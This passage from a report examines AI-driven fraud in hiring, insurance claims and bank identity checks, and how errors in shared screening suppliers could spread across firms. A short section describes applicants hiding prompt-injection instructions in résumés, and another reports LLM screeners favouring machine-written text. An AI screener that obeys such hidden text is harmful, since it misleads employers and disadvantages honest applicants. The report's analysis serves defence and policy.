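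A fraudster can exploit this by having a language model match hundreds of invented careers to hundreds of advertisements. Neither experiment included fraudulent applicants, but a screener that rewards resemblance to the advertisement rewards something very easy to fabricate. Good writing has also become weaker evidence of ability. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread AI writing led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

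Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 61 points and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79 to 30. A majority vote with two very small models cut them to 30 and 23. The voting result is less impressive than it looks, because the small models may have had little preference of any kind, justified or not, and adding two random votes to a panel would also reduce its bias.

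### Hidden instructions

An applicant can also hide text in a résumé where a recruiter won't see it, such as white letters on a white page. Software that extracts the résumé's text may pass the hidden words to the language model, which may follow instructions in them as if the employer had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which is unrelated to the injection attacks on cameras described earlier.

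It is hard to establish how often hidden instructions work on employers' systems. Success depends on how each product extracts text and separates the document from the model's instructions, and rejected applicants don't learn whether the hidden words reached the model. The experiments on self-preference didn't test such instructions, so they provide no success rate. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) offers indirect evidence that presentation matters. In part of its tests, AI-polished prose and quirks of layout were among the changes that destabilized screening results most, even though the candidate's competence stayed the same.

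An employer can compare the extracted text with the words visible on the page and flag any difference. A hidden instruction is a sign of manipulation, but a real applicant using their own name could have put it there.

### When many employers share a supplier

Fraud filters also flag honest people. Warning signs of a false identity include a thin online profile, an inconsistent education history and phrasing that reads like a translation. Immigrants, people returning to work after an illness and people who avoid social media may show the same signs.

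Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, and 100,000 honest people each apply to 20 employers. That produces 100,000 false alarms. If every employer uses an unrelated filter, the average applicant gets one flag and practically nobody gets 20. If all the employers use the same filter and it always reaches the same verdict on a person, 95,000 people get no flags and 5,000 get flagged everywhere. The employers still fill their jobs, but those 5,000 people can't escape the mistake by applying elsewhere. Buying from different suppliers should reduce the number of people flagged everywhere, but by less than it might seem, because language models often make the same errors.

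*Mobley v. Workday*, the leading US lawsuit over a shared screening supplier, concerns discrimination, not fraud detection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023, alleging that companies using Workday's software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco refused to dismiss the main claims in a bias case over Workday's hiring software, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). She allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability, and held that California law could cover applicants elsewhere because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from the state. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 also remain. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural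 grounds. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

Sellers reports that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's tools. Most of those rejections could be correct, and one person may account for hundreds of them, but the total shows how many decisions a single flaw could affect. An update could also change which applicants the flaw harms. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with paired résumés and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between model generations. An employer that audited last year's model may therefore know little about this year's.

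### What employers have changed

Some employers have gone back to meeting applicants in person. Google has reintroduced compulsory in-person interview rounds, even for some remote jobs, according to Lundin. Dawid Moczadło, a founder of the software company Vidoc, told Morse that the company now pays candidates to spend at least one full day in the office before it hires them. He had interviewed a suspected deepfake candidate who refused to hold a hand in front of his face.

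KnowBe4 now sends new employees' laptops to a collection point near the address on the application, rather than to their homes. Shop staff there ask for photo identification. The company believes this would have stopped the 2024 hire. That is plausible for a worker who was abroad, but a helper with a convincing forged card might have collected the laptop, since the check depends on how well shop staff inspect the card.

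Amazon combines AI with manual review of applicants, and says it has kept out more than 1,800 suspected North Korean workers. Nobody can tell from this number how many others got in or how many of the 1,800 were honest. Lundin describes one who did get in, a systems administrator whose company laptop was in Arizona but whose keystrokes arrived slightly late, which suggested that someone was typing from overseas. Like KnowBe4, Amazon caught its impostor by monitoring the work computer after the hiring process had missed them.

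Evidence that in-person interviews work is mostly indirect. Gartner recommends them and reports that 62% of candidates would be more likely to apply to an employer that required them, which suggests that the requirement need not deter honest applicants. But Gartner gives no figures on how much fraud these interviews catch. Meeting in person rules out a live face swap and forces a worker abroad to travel or send someone else.

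In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), several governments recommend in-person interviews but warn that fraudsters now use proxies to make in-person contact and win contracts. An employer therefore has to check that the person it met is the person doing the job. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025) relays the bureau's advice to keep images from the interview for later comparison. If the employer checked those images when handing over the laptop and again at unannounced video meetings, a stand-in would have to keep turning up. A full working day in the office is even harder to fake, because the stand-in also has to be able to do the work.

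## Can insurers trust the photographs and papers sent with a claim?

A photograph is no longer good evidence of damage on its own, because anyone with an AI editing tool can make a scratched door look crumpled. Insurers would lose money if they sent someone to inspect every damaged bumper. UK insurers are detecting record amounts of fraud, but their headline totals cover every kind of fraud and don't show how much of it involves AI.

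### Paying a small claim from photographs

A driver who has scraped a gatepost opens the insurer's app, describes what happened and uploads a few photographs, perhaps with a garage's quote. In a fully automated process, software confirms that the policy covers the damage. An image model identifies the damaged parts, classifies each for repair or replacement, and looks up the price of parts and labour. A separate model scores the risk of fraud from details such as the claimant's history. If the cost and the risk are both low, the software pays without a handler seeing the claim.

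Insurers like to settle small claims from photographs and papers because inspections are expensive compared with the sums at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer receives 10,000 small claims a year and 2% of them exaggerate the damage by £600 each. Inspecting every claim at £150 a visit would cost £1.5 million and save at most £120,000. The inspections would cover their cost only if at least one claim in four were inflated by that amount.

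Bad weather adds to the pressure on Australian insurers, who faced more than A$1.8 billion in claims from over 148,000 incidents in the first half of 2025, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australian insurers using AI to manage extreme weather claims* (2025). *AI for insurance*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, includes automated claims processing and fraud detection among its five priority uses of AI. S&P Global's *Australia's general insurers scale up AI as regulators urge risk management* (2026) describes how the country's largest general insurers are now expanding their use of AI while regulators press them to deal with the risks. One risk is that automatic payment removes the delay in which somebody might have noticed a forgery.

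### What claimants forge

The simplest forgery exaggerates real damage. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, pairs photographs of minor car and water damage with AI-altered versions that look worse. In such a case the claimant owns the car, the policy is valid and some damage did occur, so a records search may find nothing wrong.

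Other claimants invent the supporting documents. *How to tackle increasing AI fraud in insurance using blockchain* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that a man in the Netherlands submitted several travel insurance claims in early 2025 with AI-generated invoices, hospital discharge summaries and stamped doctors' notes. Travel claims suit this method because a handler may have little idea what a foreign hospital bill should look like.

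AI can also fabricate an entire incident. *The new face of insurance fraud?*, by SAS, which sells fraud detection, lists collision sites that don't exist, staged burglaries and damage that never occurred. Investigators have more to check when a crash is wholly invented than when a dent is enlarged, because a real crash may have involved another driver, a tow truck or a police report.

Some frauds need no forged documents. Insurance Business' *Sedgwick saved clients £41m amid AI fraud surge* describes a case from the claims firm Sedgwick in which a fraudster obtained authentic insurance documents online, used them to change a policyholder's contact and bank details, and then filed a modest claim. A forgery detector would not have caught the fraud, because the documents were genuine, but a claims handler noticed an irregularity.

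### Why a small edit is harder to find

A wholly generated photograph can carry traces of the generator throughout, but when someone adds a dent to a real photograph, the number plate, the driveway and the camera's noise may all be genuine. SAS calls these pictures "hybrid" images and considers them especially hard for claims handlers to spot. BitMind's detection software caught only about half of the images from tools that repaint part of a photo.

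Suppose a detector divides a photograph into 100 patches and gives each a suspicion score, typically 10 for a genuine patch and 90 for a generated one. A wholly generated photograph averages 90. A genuine photograph with a dent added across four patches averages about 13, barely above the 10 for an unedited one. Flagging any photograph with at least one suspicious patch would catch the dent. But if mud or a reflection makes 1% of genuine patches look suspicious, and the patches vary independently, this rule would also flag 63% of genuine photographs. A better detector would reduce this trade-off between missing edits and flagging genuine photographs, but would not remove it.

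The forger gets this advantage only if the tool leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Some image models redraw the whole picture, as Vinogradov found with identity cards, and so leave traces far from the edit.

Honest people also edit photographs, to brighten a dark garage or sharpen a blurred picture, so a detector can correctly flag a photograph as AI-altered when the claimant has done nothing dishonest.

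### What insurers have counted

Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. It calls the total a record, but the figure includes the Direct Line brands for the first time, after Aviva bought Direct Line in July 2025. *Aviva flags sharp rise in fraudulent insurance claims* (Araullo) reports the 2024 results, which exclude those brands. Zurich has also announced a record (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*). The Association of British Insurers (ABI) publishes a yearly total for the whole UK industry.

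| Insurer | Period | Claims | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviva, without Direct Line | 2024 | 12,700 | £127m | £10,000 |
| Aviva, with Direct Line | 2025 | 18,400 | £233m | £12,700 |
| Zurich | 12 months, announced November 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3m | £25,100 |
| All UK insurers (ABI) | 2024 | 98,400 | £1.16bn | £11,800 |

The UK total rose to £1.34 billion in 2025, according to *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals pursue higher-value claims* (Hughes, 2026). These totals all cover detected fraud, including staged crashes, exaggerated injuries and padded bills. The averages, calculated here from the published totals, suggest that much of the money is in claims far larger than one for a scraped bumper, and they provide little information about the small claims that software settles from photographs.

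Aviva reports a "growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no count. Its more detailed results, which exclude Direct Line, show a 39% rise in the value of detected motor fraud and a 15% rise in home insurance fraud. Aviva links the motor increase to more high-value attempts to inflate claims, while the home insurance fraud often involved exaggeration within a genuine claim. Either edited photographs or dishonest repair bills would fit this pattern. Better detection could also explain part of the increase, since Aviva has been investing in it.

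*'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* (Cawley, November 2026) covers an industry report that attributes a major rise in insurance fraud to AI. Showing that would require yearly counts of AI cases, which totals like Aviva's can't provide.

Surveys give only indirect evidence of digital claims fraud. Verisk, which sells fraud detection, surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 claims professionals for *Insurance fraud is entering a new era* (2026). Of the insurers, 98% agreed that AI editing tools were fuelling digital fraud. Among consumers, 36% would consider digitally altering a claim image or document, even against the insurer's rules, though that doesn't show how many would actually do it. Insurers' confidence also looks misplaced. More were very confident of detecting edits to real photos or videos (58%) than of detecting deepfakes (32%), although small edits are often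 harder for software to detect.

Andrew Gill of the Insurance Council of Australia thinks deepfakes get too much attention. In Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls*, Gill describes the country's organised fraudsters as "very organised but not particularly sophisticated" and says they reuse the same vehicles, damage photos and fake injuries in claims to one insurer after another. This is an investigator's judgement and not a count, but it is a reason not to assume that most of the new fraud uses AI.

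### When genuine evidence looks fake

In September 2026 Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worried that people were dismissing genuine claim footage as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). An industry specialist quoted by Insurance Times also sees an emerging risk that claimants will challenge insurers' own digital evidence as AI-made, and wants a stronger record of where such evidence came from.

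Genuine footage can settle a case. Aviva describes fraudsters who deliberately caused a collision and claimed £470,000. Video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene, and the case collapsed. The fraudsters would have had a better chance if they could have plausibly called the video a deepfake.

A fraud flag can harm an honest claimant before the insurer reaches a decision, because her claim leaves the automatic route and she has to wait for money she may need to repair her car. When Aviva announced its 2024 results, it was still investigating 14,600 claims for suspected fraud, more than the 12,700 fraudulent claims it had already identified. Some of the claimants under investigation were presumably honest.

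If an insurer decides that a claimant faked a photograph, she may lose more than the disputed amount. Debevoise & Plimpton explains that many US property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, and that state law may require the insurer to report the fraud. Aviva's account of home insurance fraud also describes entire claims being rejected once fraud is found. Someone with £4,000 of real water damage could therefore lose the full £4,000 because the insurer mistook one brightened photograph for a fake.

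A suspicion score shouldn't be enough to justify that. According to Debevoise & Plimpton, insurers have to weigh whether they can prove intentional and material deception rather than a mistake or an optimistic estimate. When the proof is not definitive, they often pay the undisputed amount and refuse the rest. Insurance Business' *How serious a risk is AI-driven insurance fraud?* reports that Australian insurers need strong and compelling evidence when they allege fraud in court.

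A claimant who wants to contest a flag should ask which image the insurer doubts and why. She can then offer evidence that doesn't depend on that image, such as the original file from her phone, other photographs from the same day, or a statement from a repairer who saw the damage. An inspection is best, but she has to ask for it before the repair destroys the evidence. If the insurer still refuses to pay, a UK customer can make a formal complaint and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use. Australia has a similar body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. Neither helps much if the claimant never learns that the insurer refused because of a detector's score.

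Aviva's 2025 results include the value of the fraud it detected but not the number of suspect claims that turned out to be honest, so outsiders can't tell how often it wrongly suspects a customer.

### What insurers gain and risk by sharing

Australian insurers say their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). Their main joint response is a national platform that the Insurance Council of Australia (ICA) is building with the suppliers Shift Technology and EXL. Insurers will use it to share information about fraud patterns and coordinate investigations, starting with motor claims, and it will send investigators real-time alerts (Shift Technology, *ICA to build national insurance fraud detection platform*). According to an announcement reported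 by ITIJ, a travel insurance journal, the aim is to stop fraudsters before insurers pay.

Pooling claims data is a good way to catch the recycled photographs that Gill describes, because software can find the same dent in claims to two insurers without having to decide whether the picture is real. Zurich's UK system goes beyond pictures, according to Insurtech Insights' *Zurich Strengthens Its Fraud Defences with Quantexa Real-Time AI*. It compares each new claim with a shared claims database and the Insurance Fraud Register, and looks for links between people, addresses, businesses and solicitors.

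Generative AI may make it less useful to compare photographs across claims, because a fraudster can now send each insurer a picture of a different dent. Organised groups will still tend to reuse cars, addresses and bank accounts, which pooled records can reveal. But those records are little help in catching a customer with a clean history who exaggerates one claim.

Sharing also spreads each mistake further. The image-checking module in Verisk's *Fraud Discovery* processes 20 million images a month. If a module handling that many wrongly flagged one genuine image in 1,000, it could flag almost 20,000 genuine images a month. An edit that fooled it would work at every insurer that used it and had no other check. A wrong entry in a shared fraud register could also count against an honest customer at the next insurer. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, has a broader concern about dependence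 on outside suppliers. Clyde & Co (2026) reports that in June 2026 APRA warned insurers and other firms that critical suppliers are often overseas, which makes AI risks harder to assess and manage.

### Checks that do not depend on the picture

An insurer can require customers to photograph damage with its own app, so there is no stored file to edit before the photo is sent. This should stop casual cheats, but a more determined one can photograph an edited picture on a screen or feed the app false images, as in attacks on banks' identity checks.

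Debevoise & Plimpton suggests asking for several photographs from different angles and distances, including an object to show scale. A forger then has to make the same dent look right in every view. The firm also suggests asking for original files or documents sent by post, making more site visits, and holding live video inspections in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. These precautions are sensible, but the firm gives no figures for how much fraud any of them catches.

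Records made before the claim are harder to tailor to it. *Telematics data is the one piece of claims evidence AI cannot fabricate* (2026), from the consultancy Ptolemus, makes this argument for telematics, the data that a car or a device inside it records about driving. If the sensors registered no impact at the time of an alleged crash, the insurer has a reason to investigate that doesn't depend on the photographs. The title is too strong, since someone could tamper with a device or its data. Telematics also can't show how much a dent will cost to repair, and it doesn't help with home insurance claims such as burst pipes.

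A garage's records can show which parts it ordered and fitted, but they are a real check only if the garage is independent. Aviva reports that professionals, including a small number of the loss assessors who act for customers in property claims, are attaching themselves to claims and inflating the costs. Insurers are therefore safer if they choose the garage themselves, or call a hospital on a number they have looked up rather than one printed on the invoice.

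Site inspection gives the most direct evidence, though an inspector may still mistake old damage for new. The insurer in the earlier example could afford to inspect a random 5% of its 10,000 small claims. The 500 visits would cost £75,000 and should turn up about ten exaggerated claims, worth £6,000. The visits would lose money, but the sample would include claims that the software had accepted, so the insurer could begin to estimate how much exaggeration it was missing.

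## Could one failure spread to many institutions?

Some failures already spread between institutions. In the UK, one bank's mistaken fraud report led other banks to close an innocent customer's accounts. There is no public case of a flaw in a shared AI model letting the same forgeries through at many firms at once, but such a failure would be hard to notice.

Failures can spread between firms in four main ways. A weakness in a widely used supplier's checks can let the same forgery through at every firm that uses them. A fraudulent account at one firm can count as evidence of identity at the next. A false alarm in a shared fraud database can shut an honest person out of many firms. And a supplier can break down or have its customers' documents stolen, which affects every firm that relies on it.

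### The same forgery at many firms

A method that beats a shared check at one bank can work at every other bank that uses the same check, as in the earlier example of ten banks. A fraudster might buy a program that feeds false video into the supplier's app, submit applications at one bank until one succeeds, and then use a different stolen identity at each of the others. Each bank sees what looks like one ordinary new customer. The method keeps working until a bank discovers the fraud, works out how the video got through and tells the supplier, and the supplier updates the software for all ten.

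When the World Economic Forum reviewed eight injection tools, one of its criteria was which suppliers' identity-check apps each tool could fool, with FaceTec, Onfido and Jumio as examples. Three of the tools were free and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. At those prices, a tool that beat one supplier's app would quickly pay for itself at every bank using that app. But the Forum doubted that most of the tools could reliably beat such apps.

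The closest documented example is the Amsterdam fraudster who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO. He exploited the same weakness for months, but only at that bank. His doctored selfies would probably have worked at any other bank that used the same check with the same settings. This is an inference, but it fits the finding that different detectors often miss the same fakes.

### Who supplies the checks?

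How far a supplier's flaw spreads depends on how many firms use that supplier, and the public data on this is poor. About 275 companies provide digital identity products and services in the UK, according to a government study, the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes' *Digital Identity Sectoral Analysis Report 2026* (2026). They most often offered document checks, closely followed by face and liveness checks. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for Identity Verification* (2026) covers twelve suppliers.

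A bank therefore has many suppliers to choose from, but the market may still be concentrated. Large and medium-sized firms earned 91% of the UK sector's revenue in 2023/24. The government study also found signs of consolidation, with staff cuts mainly at the larger firms and acquisitions of companies such as TrustID and Keyless. A regulator would need to know what share of all checks passes through each supplier, but nobody seems to publish those figures.

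Market shares could understate the risk of a shared failure, because suppliers buy parts from one another. Suppose ten suppliers each handle 10% of checks, and seven of them license the same liveness component. No supplier looks dominant, but a flaw in that component would affect 70% of checks.

*Datos Matrix* (2025), a market study by Datos Insights, warns that suppliers that assemble their technology from other companies' components "inherit shared vulnerabilities" and respond more slowly to new attacks than those that build all their own. The argument is reasonable, but the study doesn't count how many suppliers share which components, and Socure, a supplier that benefits from such comparisons, hosts it on its website. Products that share a component also don't always share its failures, as with the two free image detectors built on SigLIP2.

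Datos Insights also reports that financial firms are replacing separate suppliers with single platforms that handle everything from account opening to later monitoring. If so, more of a bank's defences will depend on one company, including the monitoring meant to catch what the first check missed.

### When a false account becomes evidence

A fraudster can start at the firm with the weakest check. Suppose a small lender accepts a forged licence and opens an account in a stolen name. The account creates a credit record and a few months of statements. A mobile phone company finds the credit record and approves a contract. A bank then sees a matching name, address, phone number and payment history, and offers a loan. The phone company and the bank have checked real records correctly, but those records exist because the lender missed one forgery.

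Datos Insights makes the same point about invented identities, which get through because the data checks behind them "validate correctly". It recommends looking for a burst of applications under one identity and sharing information with other firms.

A stolen identity can be used at several institutions. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, describes such a case in *DRN-5919264*, a decision from late 2025. A man it calls Mr H said that after someone stole his phone, fraudsters opened multiple accounts, loans and policies in his name. Several businesses accepted that he was the victim. The decision doesn't explain how the fraudsters passed each firm's checks, whether they used AI, or whether one account helped them open the next.

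The case does show false records counting against their victim. Mr H applied to HSBC and left out an address where he had briefly stayed with relatives. The bank found a debt in his name at that address, concluded that he had hidden the address, and reported him to a fraud database without asking him about it. He said the debt wasn't his, and the ombudsman found that HSBC had not shown otherwise. The ombudsman told the bank to withdraw the report and pay him £200.

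A successful identity check can also become evidence against the person it was meant to protect. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6096637*, Volkswagen's finance arm had received a car finance application in the name of a Mr K, with doctored bank statements. He denied making it and suggested that someone had reused papers he had supplied for business loans. The lender said the video selfie and driving licence from the application matched the ones he later provided. He asked for the images' metadata to see whether the applicant had captured them live. The ombudsman decided that the lender didn't need to analyse the images that closely, and let its fraud report about him stand.

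Nobody has established who made the application. Comparing the two faces couldn't settle whether Mr K was in front of the camera, because a good deepfake of him would also have resembled him. If he proved that he had never applied, he would probably lose the right to bring this complaint, because the ombudsman mostly hears complaints from a firm's customers.

Fraudsters are known to use one identity at several firms, as in the case of the US defence contractor described earlier. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports a claim by Socure, which sells fraud detection, that offenders are targeting more businesses and exploiting genuine identities. Cifas, which runs the UK's main shared fraud database, recorded more than 242,000 identity fraud cases in 2025, according to *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* (2026)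 by Gherson, a law firm that helps people challenge Cifas records. That count doesn't show how many identities were involved, or how often one firm accepted an identity because another had approved it.

### When a false alarm follows a person

When a Cifas member suspects fraud, it can place a marker against the person's name, which hundreds of banks, lenders, insurers and telecoms firms can see when that person applies to them. The marker lasts six years unless someone removes it, and the firm that files it doesn't have to tell the person. These details come from Lipson's *Locked out*, an investigation for Which?, the consumer group. Many people learn about a marker only after a string of refusals, which can also damage their credit score.

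The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5837390* documents the whole sequence. In March 2024 a stranger's standing order arrived in a woman's new TSB account, with the reference "care fees". Her grandmother was setting up a payment with the same reference at the time. The stranger's bank, Nationwide, told TSB that its customer hadn't authorised the payment. TSB closed the account and filed a marker. Other banks then closed her accounts or turned her down, and she went without free banking for more than a year.

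The ombudsman found that Nationwide had no record of how the standing order was set up, and thought an error was likely. TSB protested that it had relied on what Nationwide told it, but had to remove the marker, pay her £500 and refund her bank fees. This was a cascade, since one bank's report led to another's marker and then to closures elsewhere. But it started with a disputed payment and involved neither a forged identity nor an AI checker.

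A marker doesn't always stop someone from opening an account, because members can decide for themselves what to do about it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*, the payments firm Think Money admitted that in 2022 it had wrongly marked a man for a false application. It found the error and deleted the marker only after he complained in August 2025. But it had opened another account for him in 2023, while the marker was still on the database, and seems to have taken no notice of it.

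Complaints to the ombudsman give some indication of how often markers are wrong. It received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding about 31% of such cases, which would make roughly 360. Cifas told Lipson that this was tiny compared with the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022. The upheld complaints are under 0.1% of that total, but they include only people who discovered the marker, complained to the firm, and then took the dispute to the ombudsman. The man in the Think Money case would not have been counted for three years.

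None of these decisions attributes the marker to an AI detector, so the risk from AI is an inference, though a fairly short one. If a detector wrongly flags a worn licence and the bank files a marker, the error reaches firms that use a different detector or none at all, so buying checks from several suppliers wouldn't protect the applicant. Cifas's standard should help, because it requires evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous", and a suspicion score on its own is none of these. But HSBC and TSB both failed to meet that standard even with staff making the decision.

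### When a supplier breaks down

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers and left many unable to restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The failure spread across airlines, hospitals and banks because they had all installed the same software to protect their computers.

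The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites the disruption to banking and payments that day as a warning about AI suppliers. It argues that if many firms came to rely on the same AI models to serve customers, an outage could stop them from delivering vital services such as urgent payments.

An identity-check supplier could fail in much the same way. Suppose it releases a bad update and the face check stops returning results at 40 banks. Each bank can stop opening accounts, send applicants to staff who will soon have a backlog, or carry on without the face check. Stopping is safest for the bank but leaves people without an account to receive their wages. Carrying on exposes the bank to fraudsters who hear about the outage. A supplier might also switch off its service after discovering a flaw. UK Finance, the banking trade body, cites a warning from the Bank of England's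 Financial Policy Committee that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how quickly shared software can spread a fault, but not how a missed forgery would spread. Everyone could see the crashed computers, and the company had withdrawn the update before most of Europe had started work. A detector that misses a new type of forgery keeps running, and its customers record each forgery as a successful check. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this advisory group, speaking for themselves and not for the Bank, contrasted outages that spread within minutes with correlated errors that build up gradually. They thought the gradual errors might become visible only when somebody compared results across firms.

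### When thieves take the documents

Firms that check identity collect what a forger needs. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen data through 5CA, an outside company that handled customer support. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches*. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photos. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord stressed that the breach was of its supplier and not of Discord itself, but the risk to users whose documents were exposed is the same either way.

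Discord's supplier was using the photos to review appeals about users' ages. These reviews were a human fallback, and they created a collection of documents worth stealing. Some firms could avoid this by deleting each document as soon as the reviewer has finished with it.

Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, also suffered a data theft in 2026. A recruiter's data can be more useful to a forger than a chat platform's, because a recruiter that interviews by video may store both a person's identity document and a long recording of their face and voice. A forger with both could present the genuine document and animate the genuine face, and a records search would find nothing wrong. Replacing the passport would not stop the forger from using the victim's face.

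The thefts are documented, but their use against identity checks is mostly inferred. When a false account appears, investigators often can't tell where the fraudster got the document, because its owner may have sent copies to a landlord, an employer and three banks. The Amsterdam case shows that a copy can be enough to pass a check. Reading the document's chip would make stolen photos much less useful, but chips can share a flaw too, as those in Estonia's identity cards did.

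### Where there is still time to stop it

Perrow's marks of tight coupling fit some processes much better than others.

| Process | How long a step can wait | Other routes | Last good moment to stop a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Minutes, while the applicant waits | Branch visit, letter, second supplier | Before the account can borrow or move large sums |
| Instant payment | Seconds | Slower transfer | Before the money leaves |
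| Hiring | Days or weeks | In-person interview, trial day | Before the employee can log in |
| Insurance claim | Seconds if automated, otherwise days or weeks | Inspection, garage's own records | Before the insurer pays |

Instant payments are the most tightly coupled. EU law requires an instant euro payment to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review it. The steps happen in a fixed order, and the sender usually can't take the money back. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into making it. This restores some slack, but only for payments that already look suspicious. If a victim's money reaches a falsely opened account, the fraudster can forward it within seconds.

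The steps within a single account application are tightly coupled, but those that follow it are much less so. A bank doesn't have to give a new customer an overdraft, a loan and a high payment limit on the first day. The danger comes from combining fast account opening with instant payments. A bank that allows both within an hour removes the delay in which another bank, or the person being impersonated, might raise the alarm.

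Hiring is loosely coupled because an employer can repeat an interview, reorder its checks or postpone the start date, and leaving one vacancy open for another week rarely stops its work. Most of that slack disappears when the new employee logs in, as it did at KnowBe4.

Insurance claims also used to allow time to catch problems before payment, and large ones still do. Automatic payment shortens that time for small claims. An insurer could cheaply restore some of it by holding automatic payments overnight while it compares the day's photographs and bank details with those in other insurers' claims.

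Having time to stop a failure helps only if someone uses it. ABN AMRO had months to stop the Amsterdam fraudster but didn't investigate until he made a mistake. Perrow's account of tight coupling explains why an outage would spread so fast, but it explains less about missed forgeries, which can spread just as well through a loosely coupled system because nobody knows there is anything to stop.

### What financial authorities have said

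Authorities have warned repeatedly about shared AI models and suppliers, although identity checks are seldom their main concern. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, included a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers in its October report on monitoring AI. The board asked how important each service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could switch. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking such risks and found dependence on suppliers among the hardest things to monitor.

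A 2025 Bank of England paper describes more specifically how a shared error could spread. In its example, many firms rely on the same open-source components or data, and an unknown flaw makes them all misjudge the same risk. They then lend too much or charge too little until they all take losses at once. The example concerns credit, but the same steps apply if firms misjudge the risk that a customer doesn't exist. In the survey the Bank drew on, 64% of firms used AI for fraud detection or planned to, and around half of respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used.

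These warnings also mention deepfakes, but usually as a separate risk from shared models. The Financial Stability Board's November 2025 slides put common models and data under market correlations, and put deepfakes and synthetic identities under misuse and fraud. The Bank for International Settlements' executive summary *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* likewise treats similar models as a source of correlation and mentions deepfakes among "other factors". Separating the two risks makes it easy to overlook what would happen if one deepfake method beat a model that many banks share. An industry taskforce described by the Bank of England comes closer to addressing this, since its scenarios include criminals using generative AI to get around authentication controls at scale.

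Concern had grown by July 2026, when the Bank said that advances in AI brought "a significant increase" in the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. The Bank was mainly referring to AI finding flaws in software. This is also relevant to suppliers of identity checks, which are software companies that store copies of many passports.

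A 2023 UK law lets the Treasury designate a supplier shared by many financial institutions as a critical third party, which brings it under the direct oversight of financial regulators. The rules have been ready since November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any company. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister expected the first decisions before the end of the year. Large cloud companies are more likely candidates than identity-check suppliers, whose failure would inconvenience new customers but wouldn't stop existing ones from paying their bills.

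### Would a shared error stay contained?

There is no public record of correlated model errors in identity checking causing a cascade. The documented cases involve other problems, such as one weakness exploited repeatedly at one bank, one stolen identity used at many firms, a mistaken report passed between banks, or a visible software crash.

The absence of reported cascades is only mildly reassuring. To recognise one, somebody would have to discover accounts opened with forgeries at several banks, recover the original images, establish that the same supplier had passed them, and publish the result. Banks and suppliers have little reason to publish such findings. But enormous losses from a shared flaw would probably have come to light, so any cascades that have already happened were presumably small or slow.

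There is good reason to expect a failure to stay contained, because banks that share a model may set different thresholds. Suppose one supplier scores documents from 0 to 100, and three banks flag anything above 30, 50 and 70. A forgery that scores 60 gets into only the most lenient bank, and one that scores 40 gets into two. In trade research from PYMNTS (2026), nearly half of firms reported differing results across identity platforms, which suggests that verdicts vary in practice, although it doesn't show that they vary on forgeries. But a patient fraudster can practise on the strictest bank until a forgery scores low enough to pass there, say 20, and that forgery will then get into all three.

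Banks also watch what customers do after they join. An account that receives several payments from strangers and empties within the hour looks suspicious however good the passport was. This monitoring relies on different evidence from the document check, so it shouldn't miss the same fraud. But the World Economic Forum describes attackers switching between simulated devices and internet connections so that banks can't link their accounts. There is also little to monitor while an account sits unused.

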